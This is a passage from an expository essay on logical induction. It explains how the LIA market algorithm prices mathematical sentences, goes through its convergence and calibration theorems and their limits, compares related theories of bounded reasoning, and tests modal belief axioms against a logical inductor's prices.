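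A more careful trader can still exploit Alice's prices by holding only one unproved share at a time. It buys a share, waits for the proof, then buys a share of whichever theorem is next on the list that day. It misses the theorems that come up while it waits, but its worth never falls below −80 cents. The table shows how it does if the proofs are much slower still, with the proof of θₙ appearing on day 2ⁿ.

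| Day of purchase | Day of proof | Total profit after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | $0.40 |
| 4 | 16 | $0.60 |
| 16 | 65,536 | $0.80 |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits | $1.00 |

The profits come very slowly, but they have no upper limit, and exploitation doesn't depend on how fast they grow. A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing such a list at 80 cents forever, however long the proofs are.

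The trader also has to detect when a proof has arrived. Checking whether Dₙ settles a sentence may take longer than polynomial time, because it can mean going through every row of an enormous truth table. The proof in *Logical Induction* avoids this by limiting the trader to n steps of checking on day n and having it count a share as unproved until some check finishes. The trader therefore sometimes detects a proof long after it has appeared, so its purchases are even further apart than those in the table, but they never stop.

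### Why orders must vary continuously with price

A trader's orders depend on the day's prices. Alice wants to choose prices at which the traders can't gain, so her prices depend on their orders. This circularity can leave her with no acceptable price. Suppose a trader buys one share of φ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. At 49 cents it buys, and it gains 51 cents if φ is true. At 50 cents it sells, and it gains 50 cents if φ is false. At every price, it gains at least 50 cents in some world.

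*Logical Induction* therefore requires the number of shares to be a continuous function of the prices. A permitted version of the same trader buys one share at 49 cents or less and sells one at 51 cents or more. Between those prices, its order changes linearly from buying one share to selling one. At 50 cents it doesn't trade, and Alice can set that price. Likewise, any continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must have a price in between at which it doesn't trade. Continuity matters most for sentences about their own prices. If a sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, the original trader, which switches abruptly from buying to selling, would win every time.

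The requirement can be understood as limiting how precisely traders can respond to prices, since a small enough change in a price hardly affects their orders. The formulas may combine past and present prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by a quantity that is at least 1.

These ingredients are enough to define traders that use very little information. One such trader buys whichever of φ and ¬¬φ is cheaper and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, with the number equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 50 cents and ¬¬φ costs 70, it buys 0.2 shares of φ for 10 cents and sells 0.2 shares of ¬¬φ for 14 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 4 cents.

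This trader's rule doesn't estimate whether φ is true and contains no information about what φ means. In older methods that combine many experts, such as Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, each expert makes its own forecasts, and the method gives more weight to the accurate experts. A trader only has to find one kind of mistake in the combined forecast. *Logical Induction* suggests that this is a large part of why the approach works, because many simple rules can each correct a different mistake.

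### Building a market that no trader can exploit

LIA, the algorithm in *Logical Induction*, merges a growing number of traders into one each day, then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing.

LIA first needs a list of all the efficiently computable traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so LIA lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n, LIA takes the first n pairs and runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, LIA uses it. Otherwise, that trader makes no trade that day.

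LIA next caps each trader's losses. Without a cap, a foolish trader could lose so much that the merged trader lost money overall, even while a clever trader was exploiting the market. LIA therefore gives a trader a budget of b dollars. Suppose the budget is $1, some plausible world already puts the trader 40 cents down, and its next order could lose another $1.20 in that world. The trader can lose only 60 cents more, so LIA halves the order. From the next day on, that trader makes no more trades. A trader that would never exceed its budget trades exactly as it would without one.

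An exploiting trader has limited losses by definition, so some budget is large enough never to restrict its orders. But LIA has no way to determine in advance how large a budget each trader needs. It therefore runs every trader with a budget of $1, again with $2, again with $3 and so on, and adds up all the orders. The kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the third trader with a budget of $4 has a weight of 1/128. (The sum has infinitely many terms, but sufficiently large budgets all lead to the same orders, so a program can add those terms in one step.) With these weights, the merged trader can never lose more than $2 in total. Yet if any trader exploits the market, the merged trader does too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

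LIA now has to find prices for the merged trader. If that trader deals in N sentences on a given day, a list of their prices is a point in an N-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Suppose we adjust each sentence's price by adding the number of its shares that the merged trader would order at the current prices, then moving any result above 1 back to 1 and any result below 0 back to 0. Orders vary continuously with prices, so this adjustment is a continuous map from the cube to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

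At a point that does not move, one of three things is true of each sentence:

- The merged trader orders no shares of it.
- The merged trader buys shares, but the price is already $1, which is the most they can pay out.
- The merged trader sells shares, but the price is already zero, so it receives nothing for them.

It can't profit from any of these, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Brouwer's theorem shows that such prices exist but doesn't provide them, and they may be irrational. LIA therefore tries lists of rational prices one after another. For each list, it works out the merged trader's orders and what they would gain under every assignment of truth values to the N sentences. On day n, it stops at the first list where the greatest possible gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The search always ends because, by continuity, any rational prices close enough to the fixed point will meet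 this bound.

Suppose that on some day only the first two traders on the list place orders, both for φ, and that neither is anywhere near its smallest budget. At price p, the first orders 0.9 − p shares and the second orders 0.3 − p. Adding up the weights for all the different budgets gives the first trader a total weight of 1/2 and the second a total weight of 1/4. The merged order is

(0.9 − p)/2 + (0.3 − p)/4 = (2.1 − 3p)/4,

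which is zero at p = 0.7. At that price, the first trader buys 0.1 shares after weighting and the second sells 0.1. Alice's own money isn't involved, since, as an early draft of *Logical Induction* explains, such prices only move money from one trader to another.

LIA accepts any price close enough to 0.7. On day 3 it allows a gain of up to 12.5 cents, so any price from about 0.42 to 0.88 will pass. On day 10 it allows less than a tenth of a cent, so the price has to be between about 0.696 and 0.702. Early prices therefore depend a good deal on the order in which LIA tries the rational numbers.

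Over all days, the merged trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, which never exceeds $1. It therefore does not exploit the market, so no single trader does, and LIA is a logical inductor. The argument also gives a limit on each trader's gains. Suppose the third trader on the list always keeps its losses below $4 from day 3, when it joins. Its copy with a $4 budget then makes the same trades. The merged trader gains at most $1 and the other copies' weighted losses total at most $2, so this copy's weighted gains are at most $3. Dividing by its weight of 1/128 gives a limit of $384 on the trader's own gains.

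In this construction, the market learns because a trader's winnings add to the amount it can risk. A trader with a budget of $1 that is ahead by $9 in every plausible world can risk $10, so it can place larger orders and move prices further. A trader that has lost its budget no longer affects prices.

### Running time

*Logical Induction* gives no formula for LIA's running time. The paper calls it "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the rational numbers, and elsewhere calls it "abysmal".

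The search for prices shows why. If the merged trader deals in 20 sentences, LIA has to check each candidate price list against 2²⁰ (about a million) assignments of truth values. Even with prices in steps of 10 cents, there would be 11²⁰ candidate lists, or more than 600 billion billion. Real strategies would involve more sentences every day, and the steps between prices would have to become finer because the tolerance halves daily. LIA also runs up to n traders, some of which have polynomial time limits that let them run for a very long time.

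The traders are thus much faster than the market they fail to exploit. *Logical Induction* accepts this and says that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. It compares them to Solomonoff's predictor, which is uncomputable but has inspired useful methods of combining forecasts. A practical version could cover a narrow subject, use a few very fast traders and search for prices approximately. According to *Logical Induction*, only experiments could show whether such a version would learn logical patterns well, and its authors had not run any.

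### What Alice knows and what she has not worked out

The parts of the model correspond to different aspects of Alice's situation:

| Part of the model | What it represents |
|---|---|
| The theory Γ | The premises she accepts |
| The set Dₙ | What she has worked out by day n |
| The worlds plausible on day n | What she has not yet ruled out |
| The prices Pₙ | How confident she is |

An ordinary Kripke structure does not represent the difference between the first two rows. In logical induction, Alice can accept the axioms from the start while φ remains absent from Dₙ until her program finishes.

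Suppose it prints a 7 on day 500, and the deductive process lists that result. In the early days, "the digit is a 3" and "the digit is a 7" are separate basic sentences, and some plausible worlds make both true. Once Dₙ contains the fact that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, ten kinds of world remain, like the ten in the impossible-worlds model. From day 500, only worlds where the digit is a 7 are plausible.

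These worlds determine only what a trader's shares are worth; the prices do not come from weights on them. If they did, Alice would have to be certain of every tautology, because all the plausible worlds follow the truth tables. Pettigrew's logic student can price Peirce's law at 60 cents while she works through the four rows of its truth table. A trader that buys a share at that price is certain to make 40 cents, but this violates the criterion only if the trader can go on making such profits for ever.

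This freedom also has odd results. A sentence already in Dₙ may still cost less than a dollar. On any day, LIA prices all but finitely many sentences at zero, because it considers only those that the traders on its list trade. In the first few days, φ and ¬φ may both be at zero, and so may "1 + 1 = 2". As with Skipper and Bjerring's agents, a zero may mean only that Alice has not considered the question.

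LIA receives very little information from the deductive process. *Logical Induction* notes that one could number all the basic sentences and give LIA only reports such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". Everything LIA's prices reflect about arithmetic comes from patterns in these reports and from the traders that profit from those patterns. The same algorithm would work if some of the numbers stood for pixels from a camera, so one market could price logical and empirical claims together.

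Alice has no control over this process, so she can't make it work on φ when someone offers her a bet on φ. Pettigrew's account and Elga and Rayo's, by contrast, both address whether a piece of thinking is worth the effort. Changes in her credences are also hard to trace to particular steps of reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues concede this when they compare their approach with epistemic logics of belief change, calling a logical inductor's updates "not very transparent". The criterion allows the price of "87,653 is prime" to rise, fall or stay the same on the day Alice's eighth failed division of 87,653 enters Dₙ.

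## What logical induction guarantees, and when

The criterion constrains prices on any single day very little, but *Logical Induction* proves many theorems about the long-run behavior of every market that satisfies it. Most of the proofs describe an efficiently computable trader that would exploit any market lacking the property to be proved. The theorems below assume that Alice's prices form a logical inductor over a consistent theory Γ.

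### Prices settle, and the settled prices are coherent

*Convergence* is the theorem that, for every sentence X, the price Pₙ(X) approaches a limit P∞(X) as n grows. Suppose instead that the price of X fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents each time whether or not X is true. It would never own more than one share, so it would never risk more than 40 cents. A trader that bought ten shares at the first low, a hundred at the next and then a thousand would also profit from every round, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

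*Limit coherence* is the theorem that P∞ is coherent over Γ, in the sense already defined for Peano arithmetic. If the price of a theorem settled below a dollar, a trader could wait for the proof and then profit by buying a share every day. A trader could also profit if prices broke the addition law. Suppose X and Y exclude each other and settle at 30 cents each, while "X or Y" settles at 50 cents. Once Dₙ rules out the worlds where both are true, a trader can buy one share of "X or Y" and sell one each of X and Y every day. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 10 cents a day.

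This is consistent with the proof by Mercier and colleagues that no program can compute coherent probabilities over arithmetic, because Alice's prices for each day are computable but P∞ is not.

### Undecided sentences stay open

*Non-dogmatism* means that P∞(X) is less than 1 if Γ does not prove X, and greater than 0 if Γ does not refute X. The proof of the second half uses a trader that buys one share of X at 50 cents, one at 25 cents and so on, and it works because some plausible world always makes X true. The proof of the first half uses a similar trader that sells shares as the price nears a dollar.

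How far the limit stays from 0 depends on how complicated the sentence is. There is a positive constant C such that, whenever Γ does not refute X,

P∞(X) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(X)),

where κ(X) is essentially the length of the shortest program that prints X.

A stronger version covers whole theories. Suppose Γ contains only logic and Alice is considering the infinitely many axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, a logical inductor's limiting price for "the first n axioms are all true" stays above some fixed positive number however large n is. If Alice instead gave each axiom an independent 50% chance, the probability that all of them are true would be zero.

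Alice can therefore accept a new axiom ψ later and condition on it. Her conditional prices, Pₙ(X and ψ)/Pₙ(ψ) capped at 1, form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added. The cap is needed because on an early day she might price "X and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%.

### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

*Provability induction* is the theorem that, for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences X₁, X₂, X₃, …, Pₙ(Xₙ) tends to 1 if Γ proves every sentence in the sequence and to 0 if Γ refutes every one. The proof uses the careful trader that bought theorems at 80 cents and never held more than one unproved share.

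Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but Γ cannot prove this in general. For any particular input n, Γ can prove it from a full run of the program, which might not finish until long after day n. But each sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is provable and quick to write down, so its price on day n tends to a dollar as n grows, however slow the program is. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced claims without proofs, and after checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

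The result does not depend on matching the nth sentence to the nth day. If a list of theorems is efficiently computable, so is the list of every second member, or of the members numbered 1, 4, 9 and so on, and the result applies to these lists too.

### One in ten for very distant digits

Provability induction doesn't help with a list that mixes truths and falsehoods unpredictably. *Logical Induction* defines unpredictability for a reasoner with limited resources by using selection rules. A selection rule gives each day n a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The rule may use polynomial-time calculations and may depend continuously on the prices up to that day. A sequence of sentences that Γ can settle is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if, under every such rule, the weighted proportion of true sentences tends to p. *Logical Induction* proves that if an efficiently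 computable sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(Xₙ) tends to p.

Suppose p is 0.1 but the price of Xₙ repeatedly falls to 6 cents or less. A trader buys at those prices, holding no more than one unsettled share at a time. Its purchases follow a permitted selection rule, so about a tenth of its shares pay out. A hundred shares cost at most $6 and bring in about $10. If prices were too high instead, a trader could profit by selling.

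Known programs compute dₙ, the nth digit of pi, in time polynomial in n, so "the nth digit of pi is dₙ" is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. By provability induction, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to a dollar. This contradicts a literal reading of the usual illustration, in which "the nth digit of pi is a 7" should cost about 10 cents on day n, for large n, if late digits are hard to predict.

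The 10% applies to digits much further out. The formal example in *Logical Induction* uses the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows any tower of powers of fixed height. A program can quickly write down a sentence about this digit, but it can't compute the digit in time. Using such distant digits helps because a selection rule can consult Alice's prices. Her market runs far more slowly than any trader, and if it had already computed the digits, the rule could read them from its prices. The result also assumes that the digits in these positions are evenly distributed and that no permitted rule can predict them.

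Even with the right prices, Alice may look badly calibrated. Suppose a list consists of groups of 1, 10, 100, … sentences, and every sentence in a group states that the same remote digit of pi is even. She should price each sentence at 50 cents. But if the tenth group, which has a billion sentences, turns out to be true, then at least 90% of the sentences she has priced so far are true. A stronger version of the theorem handles this case by using only selection rules that add weight slowly enough for earlier sentences to be settled before the rule selects many more. Under these rules the frequency of truth is a half, and Alice's prices tend to 50 cents.

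### Any price today

These theorems all describe what happens as n grows. None of them restricts Alice's price for φ today because, as *Logical Induction* proves, any market whose prices match a logical inductor's on all but finitely many days is also a logical inductor. Alice could, for instance, price every sentence at zero on the 23rd day and still satisfy the criterion. A trader can gain or lose only a limited amount on finitely many days, so changing the prices on those days can't change whether the trader's total winnings are limited.

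Alice could therefore price "the digit is a 3" at 99 cents and "1 + 1 = 2" at 1 cent every day for a million years, then switch to LIA's prices and still be a logical inductor. Any finite record of prices is the beginning of some logical inductor, so nobody could tell from a lifetime of Alice's prices whether she was following one. Her program will settle φ on some particular day, so every price she gives it before then could be anything from zero to a dollar. For a single sentence, this is the same weakness that *Inductive Coherence* found in requiring only a coherent limit.

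The step-by-step modal logics do describe single moments. Bjerring and Skipper's logic determines what Alice can come to believe in one step from her beliefs today, but it gives her no credence in a conclusion before she takes that step. Pettigrew's norm also applies today, so if Alice has ruled out everything except the ten possible digits, her credences in them must add up to 1. The logical induction criterion would allow them to add up to 5 today and every day until her program finishes.

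### Judging the method

A defender can reply that the criterion is meant to assess methods of forming beliefs, not single credences. This seems partly right. Considered alone, φ is either true or false, and a credence of 0.1 is reasonable only because of how often similar claims are true. The theorems about sequences express this link between credence and frequency. They also show that a method that meets the criterion, if followed indefinitely, will eventually pick up every pattern of the kinds they cover.

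But a method that produces nonsense for a million years and then runs LIA also satisfies the criterion. To explain why it is worse than LIA, we need to look at the LIA algorithm itself, which limits each trader's gains from the start. The third trader on its list can gain at most $384 if it always keeps its losses below $4. If this trader makes at least 20 cents each time it buys an underpriced theorem and waits for the proof, it can do so at most 1,920 times. The million years of nonsense could let it profit this way many more times.

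This limit has little practical value, though. It doubles with each place down the list, so for the millionth trader, with the same limit on losses, it is a dollar amount with about 300,000 digits. It also limits how many mistakes LIA makes but not when it makes them, so LIA could still misprice φ today.

Another reply is that a standard for finite times may be too much to ask. *Logical Induction* proves that no program can compute a deadline for every theorem, meaning a day after which its price stays above, say, 99 cents. Suppose a program could compute such deadlines for every sentence and every margin below a dollar. We could then find out whether any sentence X is a theorem by running two searches at once:

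1. Look for a proof of X.
2. Look for a day, after the deadline for some margin, when the price of X is too low.

If X is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, then by non-dogmatism its limiting price is below a dollar, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

This proof doesn't rule out deadlines for the digits of pi, because Alice can work out in advance how long her program will take. A finite-time standard for such questions might be possible, but someone would have to decide which inferences she should have made by today. If the standard required every easy inference, she would be omniscient again. It would also have to exclude lucky guesses, since some very short rule happens to give the right answer about φ.

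Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, say without proof that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on a particular conjecture. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats part of this limitation as a research problem, noting that the theory of logical inductors sets no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimates of how much computation a task will need.

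### What logical inductors leave undone

*Logical Induction* acknowledges several limitations besides slow convergence and wasted resources. One is that nobody can direct LIA to work on a chosen question. The paper suggests that a separate algorithm might decide what to compute next, and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which facts are likely to be relevant. It calls this idea purely speculative.

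Another difficulty is reasoning about impossible suppositions. In 1993, a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. After the theorem was proved, any statement could be derived from that supposition, including "1 = 2", because a contradiction implies everything. A logical inductor might give sensible answers while some plausible worlds still make the theorem false. But its credence that the theorem is false tends to 0, so a probability conditional on that supposition is a ratio of two shrinking numbers, and no theorem guarantees that this ratio is sensible.

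Logical inductors also solve the problem of old evidence only in a weak sense. Over time, they get better at finding patterns in facts they already have. But Einstein invented a theory that explained Mercury's orbit, whereas LIA finds its "theories" by trying every polynomial-time trader in turn. The criterion doesn't settle Garber's question either, because when Alice discovers that a theory implies a known fact, the probability she gives the theory may go up or down that day.

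### Learning which bets to take

Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent by the rewards it earns instead of by its prices. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite list of options and estimates the reward, which is between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. Given a set of hypotheses, a *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions:

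- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and over the rounds where it rejects the hypothesis, the total shortfall between the promises and the rewards in those tests must grow without limit.

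In one example, the agent chooses in round t between a sure payment and a ticket that pays the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. This promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimates must be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis earn about 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same holds for promises even closer to 0.5. By the first condition, the agent must earn what it estimates. It can do so only by taking the ticket in almost all rounds where the sure payment is below 0.5, and the sure payment in almost all rounds where it is above 0.5.

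The main existence theorem shows that if every hypothesis runs within some time limit, an agent can meet both conditions using only slightly more time than that limit. This compares well with LIA's running time. The agent holds an auction in each round, in which hypotheses bid with the rewards they have earned and a small allowance. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that such an agent's long-run average reward is at least that of any option with an efficiently computable guaranteed payoff, if the agent can efficiently identify the option.

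The theory also covers offers that depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, while another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always chose the better option would contradict itself, because whichever option it chose, it would know that the other paid more. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

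These results are asymptotic, like those for logical inductors. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an agent need not bet at even odds on binary digits of pi from the start. An agent that satisfies both conditions still satisfies them if its choices change in finitely many rounds, provided later rewards stay the same. The agent estimates rewards but has no credences in sentences, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether some version of their conditions would make the reward estimates coherent.

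### Estimates from incomplete arguments

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a way to assess a single sentence at a given time. They define a *heuristic estimator* as an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess at the statement's probability. It can also estimate other mathematical quantities. It gives a default answer when it has no arguments, and new arguments can overturn any earlier estimate.

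Many such arguments assume independence. If we know nothing about how A and B are related, we estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B). For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2. Correcting for known dependencies, such as x + 2 being odd whenever x is, raises this estimate by about 30%.

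The same presumption gives sensible credences for Alice's test of whether 87,653 is prime. Before she starts, the estimate is 1/ln 87,653, or about 0.088. If we treat divisibility by different primes as independent, about 17.1% of numbers have no prime factor up to 19. Once she has tried all eight of those primes and found that none divides 87,653, the estimate rises to about 0.088/0.171, or 0.51. Personal Probabilism allowed these credences along with many others, but this argument supports these in particular.

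But presuming independence can also lead to serious mistakes. Applied to x and x + 1, it predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes with probability 1, although one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the estimates measure uncertainty due to chance but not the possibility that someone will notice a connection between the two events.

They want an estimator with six properties:

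- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and the same goes for multiples.
- A proof that a quantity is at least zero can be turned into an argument that keeps its estimate at or above zero.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- Without a reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

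Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six. To illustrate the difficulty, they describe a bad estimator that takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Before Alice runs her program, this estimator would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.5, for a total of 5, even though she can prove that exactly one of them is right. They do not require every new argument to improve an estimate, because a valid argument can be misleading until someone supplies another that corrects it.

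Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts good arguments of this kind but not spurious ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies two of the requirements, additivity and respect for proofs, for circuits built from logical operations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

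The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote the 2022 paper, has since taken up a narrower goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) aims to estimate a neural network's outputs more accurately than by running the network on random inputs. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for wide networks of a simple kind with random weights. The method, taken from an appendix to the 2022 paper, passes an approximate probability distribution through the network without running it on any particular input. This is a practical result for one kind of calculation, but it doesn't supply the general estimator.

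### Hintikka's possibilities as a guide to proofs

Huang's *On Learning to Prove* (2019) returns to possible and impossible worlds, using a theory of Hintikka's. For a fixed limit on how deeply "every" and "some" are nested, Hintikka showed how to list finitely many descriptions of what the world might be like. Each one specifies which kinds of individuals exist, and exactly one fits any possible world. Some are inconsistent, but finding out which may require a long proof. Huang puts probabilities on the descriptions and updates them as the reasoner rules some out. Logically equivalent sentences can have different probabilities in the meantime. Otherwise, the reasoner would need a theorem prover just to assign the probabilities.

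Huang uses these probabilities to guide a theorem prover, which could in principle learn them by playing a game about which descriptions are consistent. The prover is sound if it never gives probability 0 to a description it has not refuted, and it is complete once it reaches logical omniscience. Unlike the logical induction criterion, the condition for soundness applies at every moment. But it allows any positive weights, so it doesn't determine how confident Alice should be. The method is also impractical, as Huang says. With one relation, such as "less than", and only two levels of nesting, there are 2⁵¹² descriptions.

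### Deciding what to work out next

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. proposes an informal model that does include the choice of what to think about. A mathematician assigns confidences to a network of statements linked by implication. She looks for a side question whose answer would be very informative about the main conjecture, tries to settle it, updates the network and chooses again. A calculation is informative if it changes her confidence a lot, for example from 50% to 95%, even though its result was fixed all along. By this measure, Alice should divide 87,653 by 2 before she divides it by 19, because she is much more likely to find a factor that way.

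Sometimes no question she can currently ask is very informative. Suppose someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Each failed attempt gives almost no evidence about whether another arrangement would work. But each domino covers one dark square and one light one, and the board now has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, so no arrangement can work. Asvin G. argues that mathematicians often make progress by introducing a new concept, like this colouring, that makes a decisive calculation possible.

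The essay contains no theorem about the model. It leaves open the rule for updating confidences, but cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that the rule might be broadly Bayesian. The model can therefore explain why Alice would divide by 2 first, but it doesn't determine how confident she should be when the division fails.

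## Testing the axioms of modal belief on a logical inductor

A modal logic divides sentences into those Alice believes and those she doesn't, while a logical inductor gives every sentence a price. To compare the two, we need a rule that turns prices into beliefs. The simplest is that Alice believes X on day n if Pₙ(X) is at least 0.85. Other thresholds between 0.5 and 1 give the same pattern with different numbers. We can then read □X as "Alice believes X today" and test the rule of necessitation and the axioms K, D, T, 4 and 5. As before, her prices form a logical inductor over a consistent theory Γ, but Γ now has to be strong enough to describe computations, as Peano arithmetic is.

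### Believing theorems

Necessitation requires Alice to believe every theorem. She can violate it on any particular day, since the criterion allows any prices on finitely many days. If she uses LIA, she violates it every day, because LIA prices all but finitely many sentences at zero and Γ has infinitely many theorems.

Other ways of setting prices have a related problem. A program can compute Alice's prices for any given day, so it can decide which sentences she believes that day. But by a standard result in computability theory, no program can accept every theorem of arithmetic and reject every sentence that arithmetic refutes. So every day, Alice either fails to believe some theorem or believes a sentence that Γ refutes.

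Necessitation holds eventually. The price of any one theorem tends to a dollar, so after some day Alice always believes it. For an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, provability induction gives a day N, which depends on the sequence, such that for every n > N she believes the nth theorem by day n. *Logical Induction* also proves persistence of knowledge, which ensures that she goes on believing it. Bjerring and Skipper replaced necessitation with a count of proof steps. Here a waiting time replaces it, but no program can compute that time for every theorem.

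This delay allows Alice to be ignorant of φ. In a Kripke structure, a six-line argument took her from the axioms α to φ. Suppose she prices α close to a dollar and φ at 10 cents. If those prices are sensible, α → φ should also cost about 10 cents, because it is true only if α is false or φ is true. She therefore doesn't believe α → φ, although it is a theorem of logic. The argument fails at its second line, which uses necessitation, and axiom K plays no part in her ignorance.

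### Two digits and a lottery

K fails too, for a different reason. Take two neighbouring digits of pi, so far out that Alice can't compute them by day n. Let A be "the first is not a 7" and B be "the second is not a 7". Suppose that every pair of digits turns up equally often in such positions and that no permitted selection rule can predict them. By the theorem on learned frequencies, her prices on day n then tend to these values:

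| Sentence | Price | Does she believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes |
| B | 0.90 | yes |
| A and B | 0.81 | no |
| A → (A and B) | 0.91 | yes |

She believes A and believes B, but doesn't believe "A and B", so her beliefs are not closed under conjunction. The first and last rows also contradict K, since she believes an implication and its antecedent but not its consequent. She will eventually compute these two digits, but the same thing happens on each later day with a new pair.

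In a Kripke structure, A and B are both believed only if each is true in every marked world, so "A and B" is true there too. With a threshold of 0.85, A can be false in worlds that carry up to 15% of the weight, and B can be false in a different 15%.

Henry Kyburg described the best-known puzzle of this kind, the lottery paradox, in 1961. A fair lottery has a thousand tickets and one winner. If a credence of 0.999 is enough for belief, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one will win. A remote digit of pi gives Alice a similar lottery with ten tickets. She prices "the digit is not a 0", "the digit is not a 1" and so on at about 90 cents each, and "the digit is one of the ten" at close to a dollar. She believes all eleven sentences, although they can't all be true. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a bigger lottery brings it back.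 At 0.99, for example, she could use the thousand possible values of three consecutive digits.

Kyburg responded by giving up closure under conjunction, and a logical inductor fits that response well. Philosophers who want to keep closure can deny that a high credence is enough for belief. On their view, the lottery is an objection to the threshold translation but not to the prices. This seems reasonable, since Alice can place all her bets without deciding which sentences she believes.

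Axiom D, which forbids believing both X and ¬X, does better. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the prices of the nth sentence and its negation on day n add up to 1 in the limit, so on late enough days they can't both be 85 cents or more. D would rule out every inconsistent set of beliefs if K and necessitation also held, but without K it rules out only contradictory pairs, so it permits the eleven beliefs about the digit.

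What survives of K is an inequality. For coherent credences,

P(Y) ≥ P(X) + P(X → Y) − 1.

The doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. If X and X → Y each cost 95 cents, Y should cost at least 90 cents. *Logical Induction* proves a general theorem which implies that Alice learns to respect this inequality. If the truth values of the nth sentences in a fixed number of efficiently computable sequences always satisfy some linear inequality, then her prices for those sentences on day n also satisfy it, apart from an error that tends to 0. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three, the individual prices in a group rise and fall as she gets more information, but she learns to keep their sum close to $3.

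If each Xₙ provably implies Yₙ, then on late days the price of Yₙ is at least about as high as that of Xₙ. Alice's beliefs are therefore closed under single-premise consequence, except when a price is very close to the threshold.

T fails, as it should for belief, because a tenth of Alice's beliefs of the form "this digit is not a 7" are false. A calibration theorem limits how often this can happen. Take any efficiently computable list of sentences that Γ can settle, and look only at the days when she believes that day's sentence. If there are infinitely many such days and the proportion of true sentences among them converges, it converges to at least 0.85. (The theorem smooths the threshold slightly, so that sentences just above it count for less.)

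### Certainty in the limit is provability

Raising the threshold to a full dollar wouldn't rescue the axioms on any given day, because Alice may price a falsehood at a dollar that day. Her limiting prices are better behaved. Let □X now mean that P∞(X) = 1, so that Alice becomes certain of X in the limit. Two theorems determine which sentences these are:

- If Γ proves X, then P∞(X) = 1, by limit coherence.
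- If Γ does not prove X, then P∞(X) < 1, by non-dogmatism.

Alice therefore becomes certain of exactly the theorems of Γ, and □ means the same as "Γ proves". The modal properties below follow from these two theorems and standard facts about provability, but they are not theorems in *Logical Induction*.

In □□X, the inner □X has to be a sentence that Alice can price. "Γ proves X" is true in exactly the right cases, so we can use that. (A sentence about the limit of her prices is true in the same cases, but Γ might be unable to prove the two equivalent.)

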